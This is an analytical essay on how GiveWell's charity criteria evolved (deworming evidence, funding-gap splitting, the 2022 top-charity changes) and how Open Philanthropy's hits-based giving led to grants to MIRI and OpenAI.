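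The political theorist Iason Gabriel objected on grounds of justice that donors who seek the largest total gain will tend to overlook people who are disabled, illiterate or living in remote places, because helping them costs more or achieves less. GiveWell does consider how fairly a charity distributes its goods, but mainly because unfairness can cause local conflict or leave out the people who would benefit most. It doesn't count fairness as a benefit in itself, so this doesn't answer Gabriel's objection for people who do.

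GiveWell wrote on its criteria page that it focused on direct aid because many people had tried to address the root causes of poverty without reaching strong conclusions or producing successful programs. It considered such work speculative, slow and best suited to donors who know a field well. It also argued that direct aid helps people tackle their communities' problems themselves, and that they often understand those problems better than foreign donors do. These arguments explain why a list for busy donors leaves out political work, but they don't show that political work does less good.

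In his reply to the forum, Singer argued that effective altruists would support large-scale reform if its expected value were higher, so evidence that another strategy works better could not refute effective altruism. Kuhn, in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, called this reply a rhetorical move. It defends the goal of doing the most good, but the critics had asked whether these donors were likely to notice a better political strategy. GiveWell's evidence criterion made that unlikely, since campaigners for better government can seldom offer evidence from repeated trials.

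Singer's practical argument is stronger. Donors often do not know the root causes of poverty, or cannot change them, and treating the symptoms still saves lives. He repeated it in The Japan Times (2018) after 15 economists, including Deaton, criticised "the 'aid effectiveness' craze".

GiveWell later funded some policy work, but kept it separate from its top charities. In *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* (August 2022), GiveWell said it supported public health advocacy because the potential benefit was so large, even though a grant might achieve nothing. This partly answers the critics, but it is very different from the reforms they had in mind. Deaton, for example, had told his students to go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade and harmful trade deals.

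### Deworming and the evidence criterion

Deaton also cited deworming as a case where the evidence was in dispute. The dispute is about whether treatment improves children's lives. The pills are cheap and safe and kill the worms, and where worms are common, the World Health Organization recommends treating all children once or twice a year without testing them first. By the end of 2016, GiveWell was recommending four deworming charities.

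The case for deworming rests largely on one trial in Kenyan schools. In 2004, the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported that deworming had raised school attendance there. Researchers who later traced the same children found that those treated for longer earned more as adults. GiveWell's recommendation depended heavily on the chance of such income gains.

In 2015 epidemiologists including Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey published a re-analysis of the trial. A doctor then wrote to the *London Review of Books* that they had "debunked" its findings on education, in a letter reprinted by Leiter (2015), in *More on “Effective [sic] Altruism*. "Debunked" is too strong, because the epidemiologists corrected errors and found the evidence on attendance weaker than Miguel and Kremer had, but did not show that deworming has no effect or study adult earnings.

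Other research was a bigger problem for GiveWell. Reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, examined 45 studies and could not tell whether deworming affects school attendance. They also found surprisingly few health benefits. The Campbell Collaboration, which reviews research on social programs, found little reliable evidence that mass deworming does good. Deaton suspected that the effect varies with climate and sanitation, in which case a trial in one part of Kenya is a weak guide to other places.

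In December 2016 GiveWell conceded that it seemed puzzling to rely on evidence yet recommend deworming, for which two respected organisations had found little evidence. GiveWell answered that deworming had a high expected value.

Suppose a dollar spent on deworming has a 10% chance of doing 150 times as much good as a dollar given in cash to a poor household, and a 90% chance of doing none. On average it does 15 times as much good as cash, so a donor who requires at least 10 times as much would fund it. If the chance of success is only 5%, the average falls to 7.5 times and the donor would turn it down. The decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure. GiveWell included in its model what it called an "educated guess" of how likely a key deworming study was to find the same results if repeated.

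Using such a guess is better than ignoring the doubt, and it follows Karnofsky's advice to discount striking results, but critics can still dispute it. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, argued that the income gains from deworming fade over time. Its criticism led GiveWell to consider changing its estimate and how it explained its modeling decisions. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) praised GiveWell's progress in handling uncertainty but called for better justification of its subjective inputs.

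Deworming was a poor fit for the evidence criterion, which calls for rigorous and ideally repeated studies. It qualifies if the benefit is killing worms, but the main reason to recommend it was higher adult income, and GiveWell had only one main trial of that effect. According to GiveWell's *Raffles, Deworming, and Statistics*, a 2024 post, deworming most likely has very little effect on livelihoods, if any. GiveWell's recommendation rested on cost-effectiveness, because the pills are so cheap that a small chance of a large gain was enough to justify it. GiveWell published this reasoning, but a donor who knew only that top charities needed strong evidence would have misunderstood the recommendation.

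### Leaving funding gaps open

Room for more funding became harder to apply once one donor could afford to fill every funding gap. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to give a charity all it needs. If Alice learns of Bob's plan, she does best to give her money elsewhere. The same is true of Bob if he learns of hers, so neither has a reason to be honest about their plans.

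GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considers three ways for Good Ventures to share the funding of charities with GiveWell's smaller donors. In the first, which GiveWell called "funging", Good Ventures would wait to see what others gave and then fill the remaining gaps. The charities would get all they needed, but a small donor's gift would only reduce what Good Ventures paid. In the second, Good Ventures would match other gifts dollar for dollar, but the amount it gave would then depend on other people's decisions. In the third, which GiveWell called "splitting", Good Ventures would commit to a fair share in advance and pay no more, whatever others did.

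GiveWell chose splitting and advised Good Ventures to give the greater of two amounts, either the $24.9 million needed to cover the most valuable gaps or half the total of all the gaps GiveWell considered suitable for small donors. The second amount was larger, so GiveWell recommended about $44.4 million.

Benjamin Hoffman called this "funding gap theater" in *GiveWell*, the first post in a series. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for about $3,500. If Good Ventures filled the foundation's funding gap, small donors could no longer save a life at that price. Leaving part of the gap open kept the figure true for small donors, but Hoffman pointed out that more children would then die of malaria. He thought Good Ventures should fund the top charities fully if they were better than its next-best use of the money, and otherwise not at all.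 Karnofsky had said his extremely tentative best guess was that they were better.

Hoffman was not worried about crowding out small donors, because people who wanted to fund bednets would probably find something else worthwhile. In his summary, *GiveWell and partial funding*, he added that splitting the funding gave donors the false impression that Good Ventures both considered the top charities among the best uses of its money and could not afford to fund them fully. He suggested offering refunds to donors who felt misled.

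Suppose a charity needs $10 million. Under splitting, Good Ventures and the small donors each pay $5 million, and Good Ventures keeps $5 million for later. Under full funding, Good Ventures pays all $10 million and the small donors spend their $5 million elsewhere. The charity gets $10 million either way, so splitting is better if Good Ventures would use the spare $5 million better than the small donors would. But if the small donors give only $2 million under splitting, the charity is $3 million short and Hoffman's case is much stronger.

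Karnofsky gave roughly this defence, saying that Good Ventures had fully funded whatever looked much better than the use of its last dollar. For the closer cases, he guessed that full funding would have made Good Ventures' own money do slightly more good, but that displaced donors' money would have done less, and that this loss would have outweighed the gain. He thought he had a good sense of where most of the displaced donors' money would have gone, but he gave no figures that would let outsiders check this.

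Open Philanthropy (2016) also consulted an economist, S. Nageeb Ali, who had not heard of splitting before but called it a defensible solution. Carl Shulman pointed out that splitting only delays the problem. Any gap that small donors leave this year adds to the charity's needs next year, which raises Good Ventures' share, while that share falls if small donors give more than expected.

GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped splitting in 2016. Good Ventures then set a budget for the top charities based on its total giving and priorities, not the size of their funding gaps. Hoffman had also objected that the same staff advised both the public and one very large donor, and wanted separate organisations with separate offices. Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

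By 2026 Good Ventures' giving followed a rule closer to Hoffman's. Coefficient Giving explains in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it tries to equalise its funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness it will accept, with GiveWell's. If one bar is higher, the same money does more good when it is moved towards that bar. Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their commitment for 2026 from $175 million to $1 billion. They described the increase as a one-off, made mainly because they expected much larger donations in future.

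### The changes of 2019 and 2022

GiveWell had traditionally relied on quantitative evidence, often from randomised trials. In 2019 it widened its research to include opportunities that needed other kinds of information to assess. An early example was a grant to the Innovation in Government Initiative, which helps governments adopt programs backed by research. GiveWell still limited itself to helping people alive today, mainly through global health and development, and still aimed to publish its full reasoning.

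In August 2022 GiveWell kept the four original criteria for all its grants, and added four more for top charities:

- GiveWell has directed at least $10 million to the program in one grant, or $20 million in several, and has supported it for at least a year.
- The program has a high likelihood of significant impact, as opposed to a lower likelihood of enormous impact.
- The case for funding usually rests on the direct benefit, not on what GiveWell might learn.
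- The program has funding gaps that meet GiveWell's current bar for cost-effectiveness.

Five programs lost their place. Four were deworming programs, run by Evidence Action (Deworm the World), the SCI Foundation, Sightsavers and the END Fund, and they did not offer a high likelihood of significant impact. The fifth, GiveDirectly, failed on cost-effectiveness because programs then had to be 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and GiveDirectly's own cash program was the benchmark. GiveWell had not directed extra money to GiveDirectly since 2015, apart from small incentive grants.

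One reader congratulated GiveWell on finally changing its mind about deworming. GiveWell replied that it had changed only its criteria and would keep funding deworming from other money. But the new criteria did address one of the critics' objections, because GiveWell no longer gave a program as uncertain as deworming the same label as bednets. GiveWell also had practical reasons for the change, telling its board that it wanted a list that was easier to manage and better reflected its work.

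GiveWell opened the All Grants Fund for donors willing to accept more risk. The fund can support any program that meets GiveWell's bar. In 2021 GiveWell had already directed about $190 million, over a third of its total, to programs outside its list of top charities. It had also recommended a grant to expand syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy, which it estimated could do about 35 times as much good as cash transfers.

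GiveWell warned about fungibility in other charities in 2009, and the problem later applied to its own funds. It told donors that a gift for the top charities might lead it to move flexible money to other programs, so the gift's effect could be elsewhere. In June 2024 GiveWell explained that it could not tell a donor in advance what an extra gift would pay for. It adjusts grants throughout the year according to the money available, for example by funding a program in two countries instead of one.

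The bar for cost-effectiveness also changes with the money available. GiveWell (2022) proposed raising it from 6 times the value of cash to 10 times when it expected to receive less money than planned and had found more programs worth funding. The bar was down to 8 times by early 2026, and GiveWell then lowered it to 6. A program can therefore pass in one year and fail in another even if it works equally well in both.

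### The criteria in 2026

On its process page, last updated in September 2026, GiveWell still separates general criteria for all grants from additional criteria for top charities. The list of top charities has the same four programs as in August 2022. The costs and evidence ratings below come from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, and the amounts come from its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), which covers February 2025 to January 2026.

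| Charity | Program | Cost per life saved, 2022–2024 | Evidence rating | Directed in 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | Bednets | $5,500 | Exceptionally strong | 55.1 |
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | Very strong | 27.7 |
| New Incentives | Cash for bringing babies to be vaccinated | $4,500 | Exceptionally strong | 21.7 |
| Malaria Consortium | Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 | Exceptionally strong | 20.0 |

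These four received $124.6 million that year, down from $302.3 million the year before. This was 29% of the $427 million GiveWell directed. The other 71% went to programs outside the list, which had never before received the majority. GiveWell attributed the shift to the charities' particular funding needs in 2025, not to a lower opinion of their programs. It raised $616 million in the same period and expected to direct close to $1 billion or more in 2026.

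GiveWell now warns donors on its website that the Top Charities Fund's high bar for evidence may limit how cost-effective the fund's grants can be. It recommends that fund to donors who want high confidence, and the All Grants Fund to those who want the highest expected impact and can accept more risk.

GiveWell also checks more of its past predictions. Hoffman had asked it to publish estimates of what its charities had achieved, not just forecasts. In 2025 it began publishing "lookbacks", which compare its forecasts for a grant with what happened, usually two to three years after it recommended the money. It has published them for grants to New Incentives, Helen Keller Intl and Deworm the World, among others. According to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026), GiveWell also increasingly pays for new evidence instead of relying on what already exists.

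## Hits-based giving and Open Philanthropy's move into AI safety

In July 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell could not keep choosing charities as it had since 2007. It had been "passive", giving unrestricted money to organisations with their own plans, and it had supported only "proven" programs, where evidence let a donor be reasonably confident of the result. He expected this approach to produce no more top charities soon. GiveWell could have waited for new ones to appear while checking its existing choices more deeply, but he thought donors would miss too many chances to do good if it did.

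For a board meeting that August, GiveWell listed five options:

1. Keep both requirements, and perhaps shrink.
2. Relax one of them.
3. Relax both.
4. Relax both for a part of GiveWell with a cap on its hours.
5. Relax both, but make sure there are enough proven charities to absorb what donors want to give them.

GiveWell preferred the last option. Its staff believed that the best opportunities might not meet the existing criteria, and admitted that new areas excited them more than further checks on old ones. The amount of money large funders could give was another reason. Donors giving up to $250,000 a year had given the top charities $3.25 million in 2011, while Good Ventures alone had given $1.1 million in 2012, and GiveWell guessed that large funders would offer substantially more over the next decade. It said it would have faced the same choice without Good Ventures, because it had been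 considering project funding since February 2011.

In September 2011, GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, an experimental branch open to any cause. A year later, Karnofsky (2012) reported in *Recent Board Meeting on GiveWell’s Evolution* that GiveWell would stop sharply separating Labs from its traditional research, because most of its research was now experimental in some way. It would still keep a separate list of top charities and try to find enough of them for its donors. Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

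Some of GiveWell's followers worried that it would become less systematic and transparent in causes where results are hard to measure. Karnofsky (2012), in *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction*, called this a real risk. But he argued that GiveWell could hardly urge other philanthropists to be open if it was open itself only in global health, where measurement is easiest.

### The argument for hits

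In April 2016 Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He had no preference in principle between a safe grant and a risky one with the same expected value, but he expected the best opportunities to be risky. This was partly because philanthropists can tolerate failure better than governments, which have to justify their spending to a wide public, and investors, who have to make a profit.

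Karnofsky also cited historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Carl Shulman had cited the Green Revolution in arguing against Karnofsky in 2011, and it was now one of Karnofsky's main examples. Karnofsky acknowledged that people remember the successes and forget the failures, but replied that these funders would have been on any short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields, so he had not picked them from a large pool. That is a reasonable reply, but it does not address how many of their other projects failed.

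Karnofsky then rejected any rule that would have discouraged successes on this scale. A funder who requires strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already paid to explore. Deferring to experts has a similar effect, since changing expert opinion on an important subject would itself be a hit. He thought it a bad sign if no experts agreed with a grant, but he was prepared to take sides when they disagreed. He also did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing, and thought that requiring this might lead staff to avoid good grants that were hard to explain.

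Suppose a funder has $20 million. Spending it on bednets, at $5,000 per life saved, would save 4,000 people. Now suppose the funder instead makes 20 unrelated grants of $1 million, each with a 5% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 95% chance of achieving nothing. On average one grant succeeds, so the expected result is 10,000 lives saved, two and a half times as many as bednets would save. However, there is a 36% chance that every grant fails.

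| Chance that each grant succeeds | Expected lives saved | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 36% |
| 2% | 4,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 82% |

The portfolio does better than bednets only if each grant has more than a 2% chance of success, and the funder will not find out quickly whether that is true. Twenty failures in a row would be unsurprising whether each grant had a 5% or a 1% chance. A hundred in a row would help distinguish the two, because the probability of that is below 1% if each grant has a 5% chance, but 37% if each has a 1% chance. If the grants all depend on one assumption, such as a certain technology arriving soon, they will tend to fail together and the funder will learn even less.

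### What replaced the four criteria

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how feasible progress is). Importance served much of the same purpose as cost-effectiveness did at GiveWell. Karnofsky would ideally have put a probability on every outcome, but in practice he looked at how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if it was misguided.

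Neglectedness partly replaced room for more funding as a criterion. Karnofsky was wary of projects that suited another funder, because that funder might have paid for them anyway or declined for good reasons.

He relied mainly on people instead of evidence of effectiveness. His ideal grant was one that a trusted, deeply informed staff member was very excited about, even if it sounded strange to him at first. He would question that person about the weak points but would not demand a full explanation. Grants formally needed his and Cari Tuna's approval, but he wanted the person who knew most about a cause to make the decisions. He also favoured giving good leaders money with few conditions. GiveWell had considered relaxing both "passive" and "proven" in 2012. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had dropped the requirement for proof, but it still preferred to let organisations set their own plans.

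This reliance on people makes conflicts of interest more serious. Karnofsky wrote that he and many of his staff had close social ties to effective altruists, and that he would lose some of his most valued advice if his friends had to stand aside. He wanted staff to tell whoever made the decision about their connections, and to look for opposing views. From August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, so outsiders could no longer check those relationships themselves.

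Open Philanthropy had already given up full transparency. Karnofsky (2016) announced that September, in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, that it would no longer write in detail about every grant. It would normally publish the date, amount and recipient, and would explain its main choices. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI that only outlined his reasons, and readers without specialist knowledge had offered few useful criticisms. In contested areas, publishing a grantee's plans could also help the grantee's opponents.

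Karnofsky considered near-complete disclosure right for GiveWell, which asks the public to follow its advice, but unnecessary for a funder that mainly advises one foundation. The distinction is fair, but it is a retreat from his 2012 argument. GiveWell had found its mistake about VillageReach by re-examining a detailed public case, and critics can check little in a one-line database entry.

### The Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2012

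The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 to prepare for machines more intelligent than people. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy assessed it under different rules. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

Low probabilities alone did not trouble him. He would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had trusted the figure. He used the term "Pascal's Mugging" for cases where he had no real sense of the probability and was expected to act because the stakes were so large. Nick Beckstead replied that people can often be confident that a probability is above some low threshold without being able to state it exactly.

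In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff and asked GiveWell's usual question about room for more funding. They said they had no immediate plans for more money, though a future project to build a safe AI might cost several million dollars a year. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky also wanted to see an impressive achievement, such as a commercially successful innovation in speech recognition, but the staff worried that publishing knowledge useful for building AI could be dangerous.

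That May, Karnofsky discussed the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the Institute. In their record of the conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky answered that people who know nothing about bombs are unlikely to help by thinking up ideas for the bomb squad. Dario Amodei, who joined the conversation, doubted that the bomb comparison was right at all. Tallinn agreed that the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was then doing.

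In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long review explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. One of his objections was that the Institute's main aim, a mathematically "Friendly" AI, was extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

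He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. He called a program that carries out its own plan an agent. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, as nearly all software was, and thought there was an over 90% chance that the Institute's idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

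In the rest of the review, Karnofsky assessed the organisation and saw few achievements, few expert endorsements and no clear goals by which to judge it. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, commented that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or not clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky already considered preventing global catastrophes a promising cause, and he suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until a better organisation appeared.

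### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and turned to technical research. In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest it had received. The same month Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* why he now supported work on AI risk.

The main reason was a change in Karnofsky's view of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that if few experts shared MIRI's concerns, they must have good arguments against them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met more people who worked in AI, and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a case similar to MIRI's. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which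 I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack the book. Instead it drew a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem in aligning AI with human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researchers using his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the counterarguments he had assumed experts had did not exist, and he concluded that no field had real expertise on the question.

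This was a good test because he had a clear expectation that turned out to be wrong. It supports taking AI risk seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular organisation could reduce it.

His general outlook had also changed. He used to doubt any project without "feedback loops", meaning repeated chances to try something, see the result and adjust. He then read history and found that more people than he expected had achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning. One was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued early on for women's equality and the abolition of slavery.

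In 2011 he had argued that a donor should adjust a rough estimate towards a prior, and adjust it more the larger its likely error. The historical cases bear on the prior. If large successes are more common than he had thought, a claim of enormous impact deserves more belief, which would partly support Shulman's objection that his prior had too thin a tail.

He also came to think that MIRI's leading staff did not rely on tiny probabilities and would usually argue for a chance of at least 1% or 10%. This reduces the worry about Pascal's Mugging, although the Institute had already told him in 2011 that it rejected such arguments.

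Karnofsky seems to have answered the part of the argument about the prior but set aside the part about the error in the estimates. Nobody had measured how wrong a figure such as 1% might be, and looking at the best plausible outcome favours the extravagant estimates that the 2011 formula cuts most. Trusting people who have thought hard about a subject may reduce the error, but outsiders can't tell by how much, and some of the people Karnofsky trusted were his friends. He called his reasons "far from conclusive", and still thought that giving to GiveWell's top charities was highly defensible for people with little time.

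### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI closely before making the 2016 grant. Beckstead, who had debated Pascal's Mugging with Karnofsky in 2010 and by then worked for Open Philanthropy, led the investigation. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review, most of them about how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it can't check. Four technical advisors, including Amodei, and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Another staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

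The reviewers were mostly unimpressed, although one paper impressed its reviewer. They compared the total output to one to three years' work by an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they discussed the work at greater length than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress.

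Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations". It thought its own judgement might be wrong, wanted a variety of approaches in a small field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early. It also noted that MIRI could use more money, so room for more funding still counted. Under GiveWell's criteria, the reviews would probably have ruled out a grant, but a hits-based funder could treat its own uncertainty as a reason to give.

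A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work very favourably. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research after weighing its advisors' opinions on balance, but it now saw a better case that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of producing something extremely valuable. In 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years, bringing the three grants to $6.9 million.

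### OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a much larger grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this partnership instead. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its influence over OpenAI, and only a little from the research the money would fund.

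Open Philanthropy reasoned that its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important in that case, and have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety. It also expected that a seat on OpenAI's board would help it respond to whatever happened.

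The announcement disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied on its advisors' views in judging which laboratories mattered most, and two of those advisors worked for the one it chose. It had also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and the connections don't show that the decision was wrong. Five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures.

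Benjamin Hoffman criticised the grant within weeks. In the comments on his post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), one reader wrote that she knew of nobody who took the partnership as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already thought about AI safety than about someone deciding a year later where to put resources for it, who would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's grantees.

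Later critics asked whether the money had helped OpenAI grow and what the board seat had achieved. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky thought that OpenAI would still have started without the grant, and would most likely have just raised money from investors sooner. Karnofsky had used the seat to keep safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but it was hard to know what would have happened without him.

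Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. Spending $30 million would then give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. The $30 million would add much less to the chance of a breakthrough if OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere, and its original funders had spoken of giving up to $1 billion.

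If the money was easy to replace, it probably did little to speed OpenAI up, and the case for the grant depends almost entirely on the board seat. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. The discussion described Karnofsky's role only in general terms, which is too little to judge whether the seat was worth $30 million.

### The forecast and the grants in 2026

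Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, before it became Coefficient Giving. According to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*, the organization had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025, to causes including global health and scientific research. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, which equals up to a quarter of that sum, so hits-based giving has not replaced giving based on strong evidence.

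The case Karnofsky made in 2016 and 2017 has held up well as a forecast about AI. AI systems now do work in software and mathematics that most experts did not expect until much later, and OpenAI is one of the few companies that build the most capable systems. Many of these systems act as agents, contrary to what Karnofsky expected in 2012. It is still unclear whether advanced AI will escape human control, the danger that most concerned MIRI.

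A good forecast does not show that the grants did good. Its accuracy may even count against the case for funding MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisors strongly agreed that the MIRI research they had reviewed was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind today's systems. MIRI may still have done good in other ways, for example by drawing people into the field. The forecast's accuracy also meant that any influence Karnofsky had on safety at OpenAI mattered more than it would have at a minor laboratory, as did any help the money gave OpenAI in building more powerful AI sooner.
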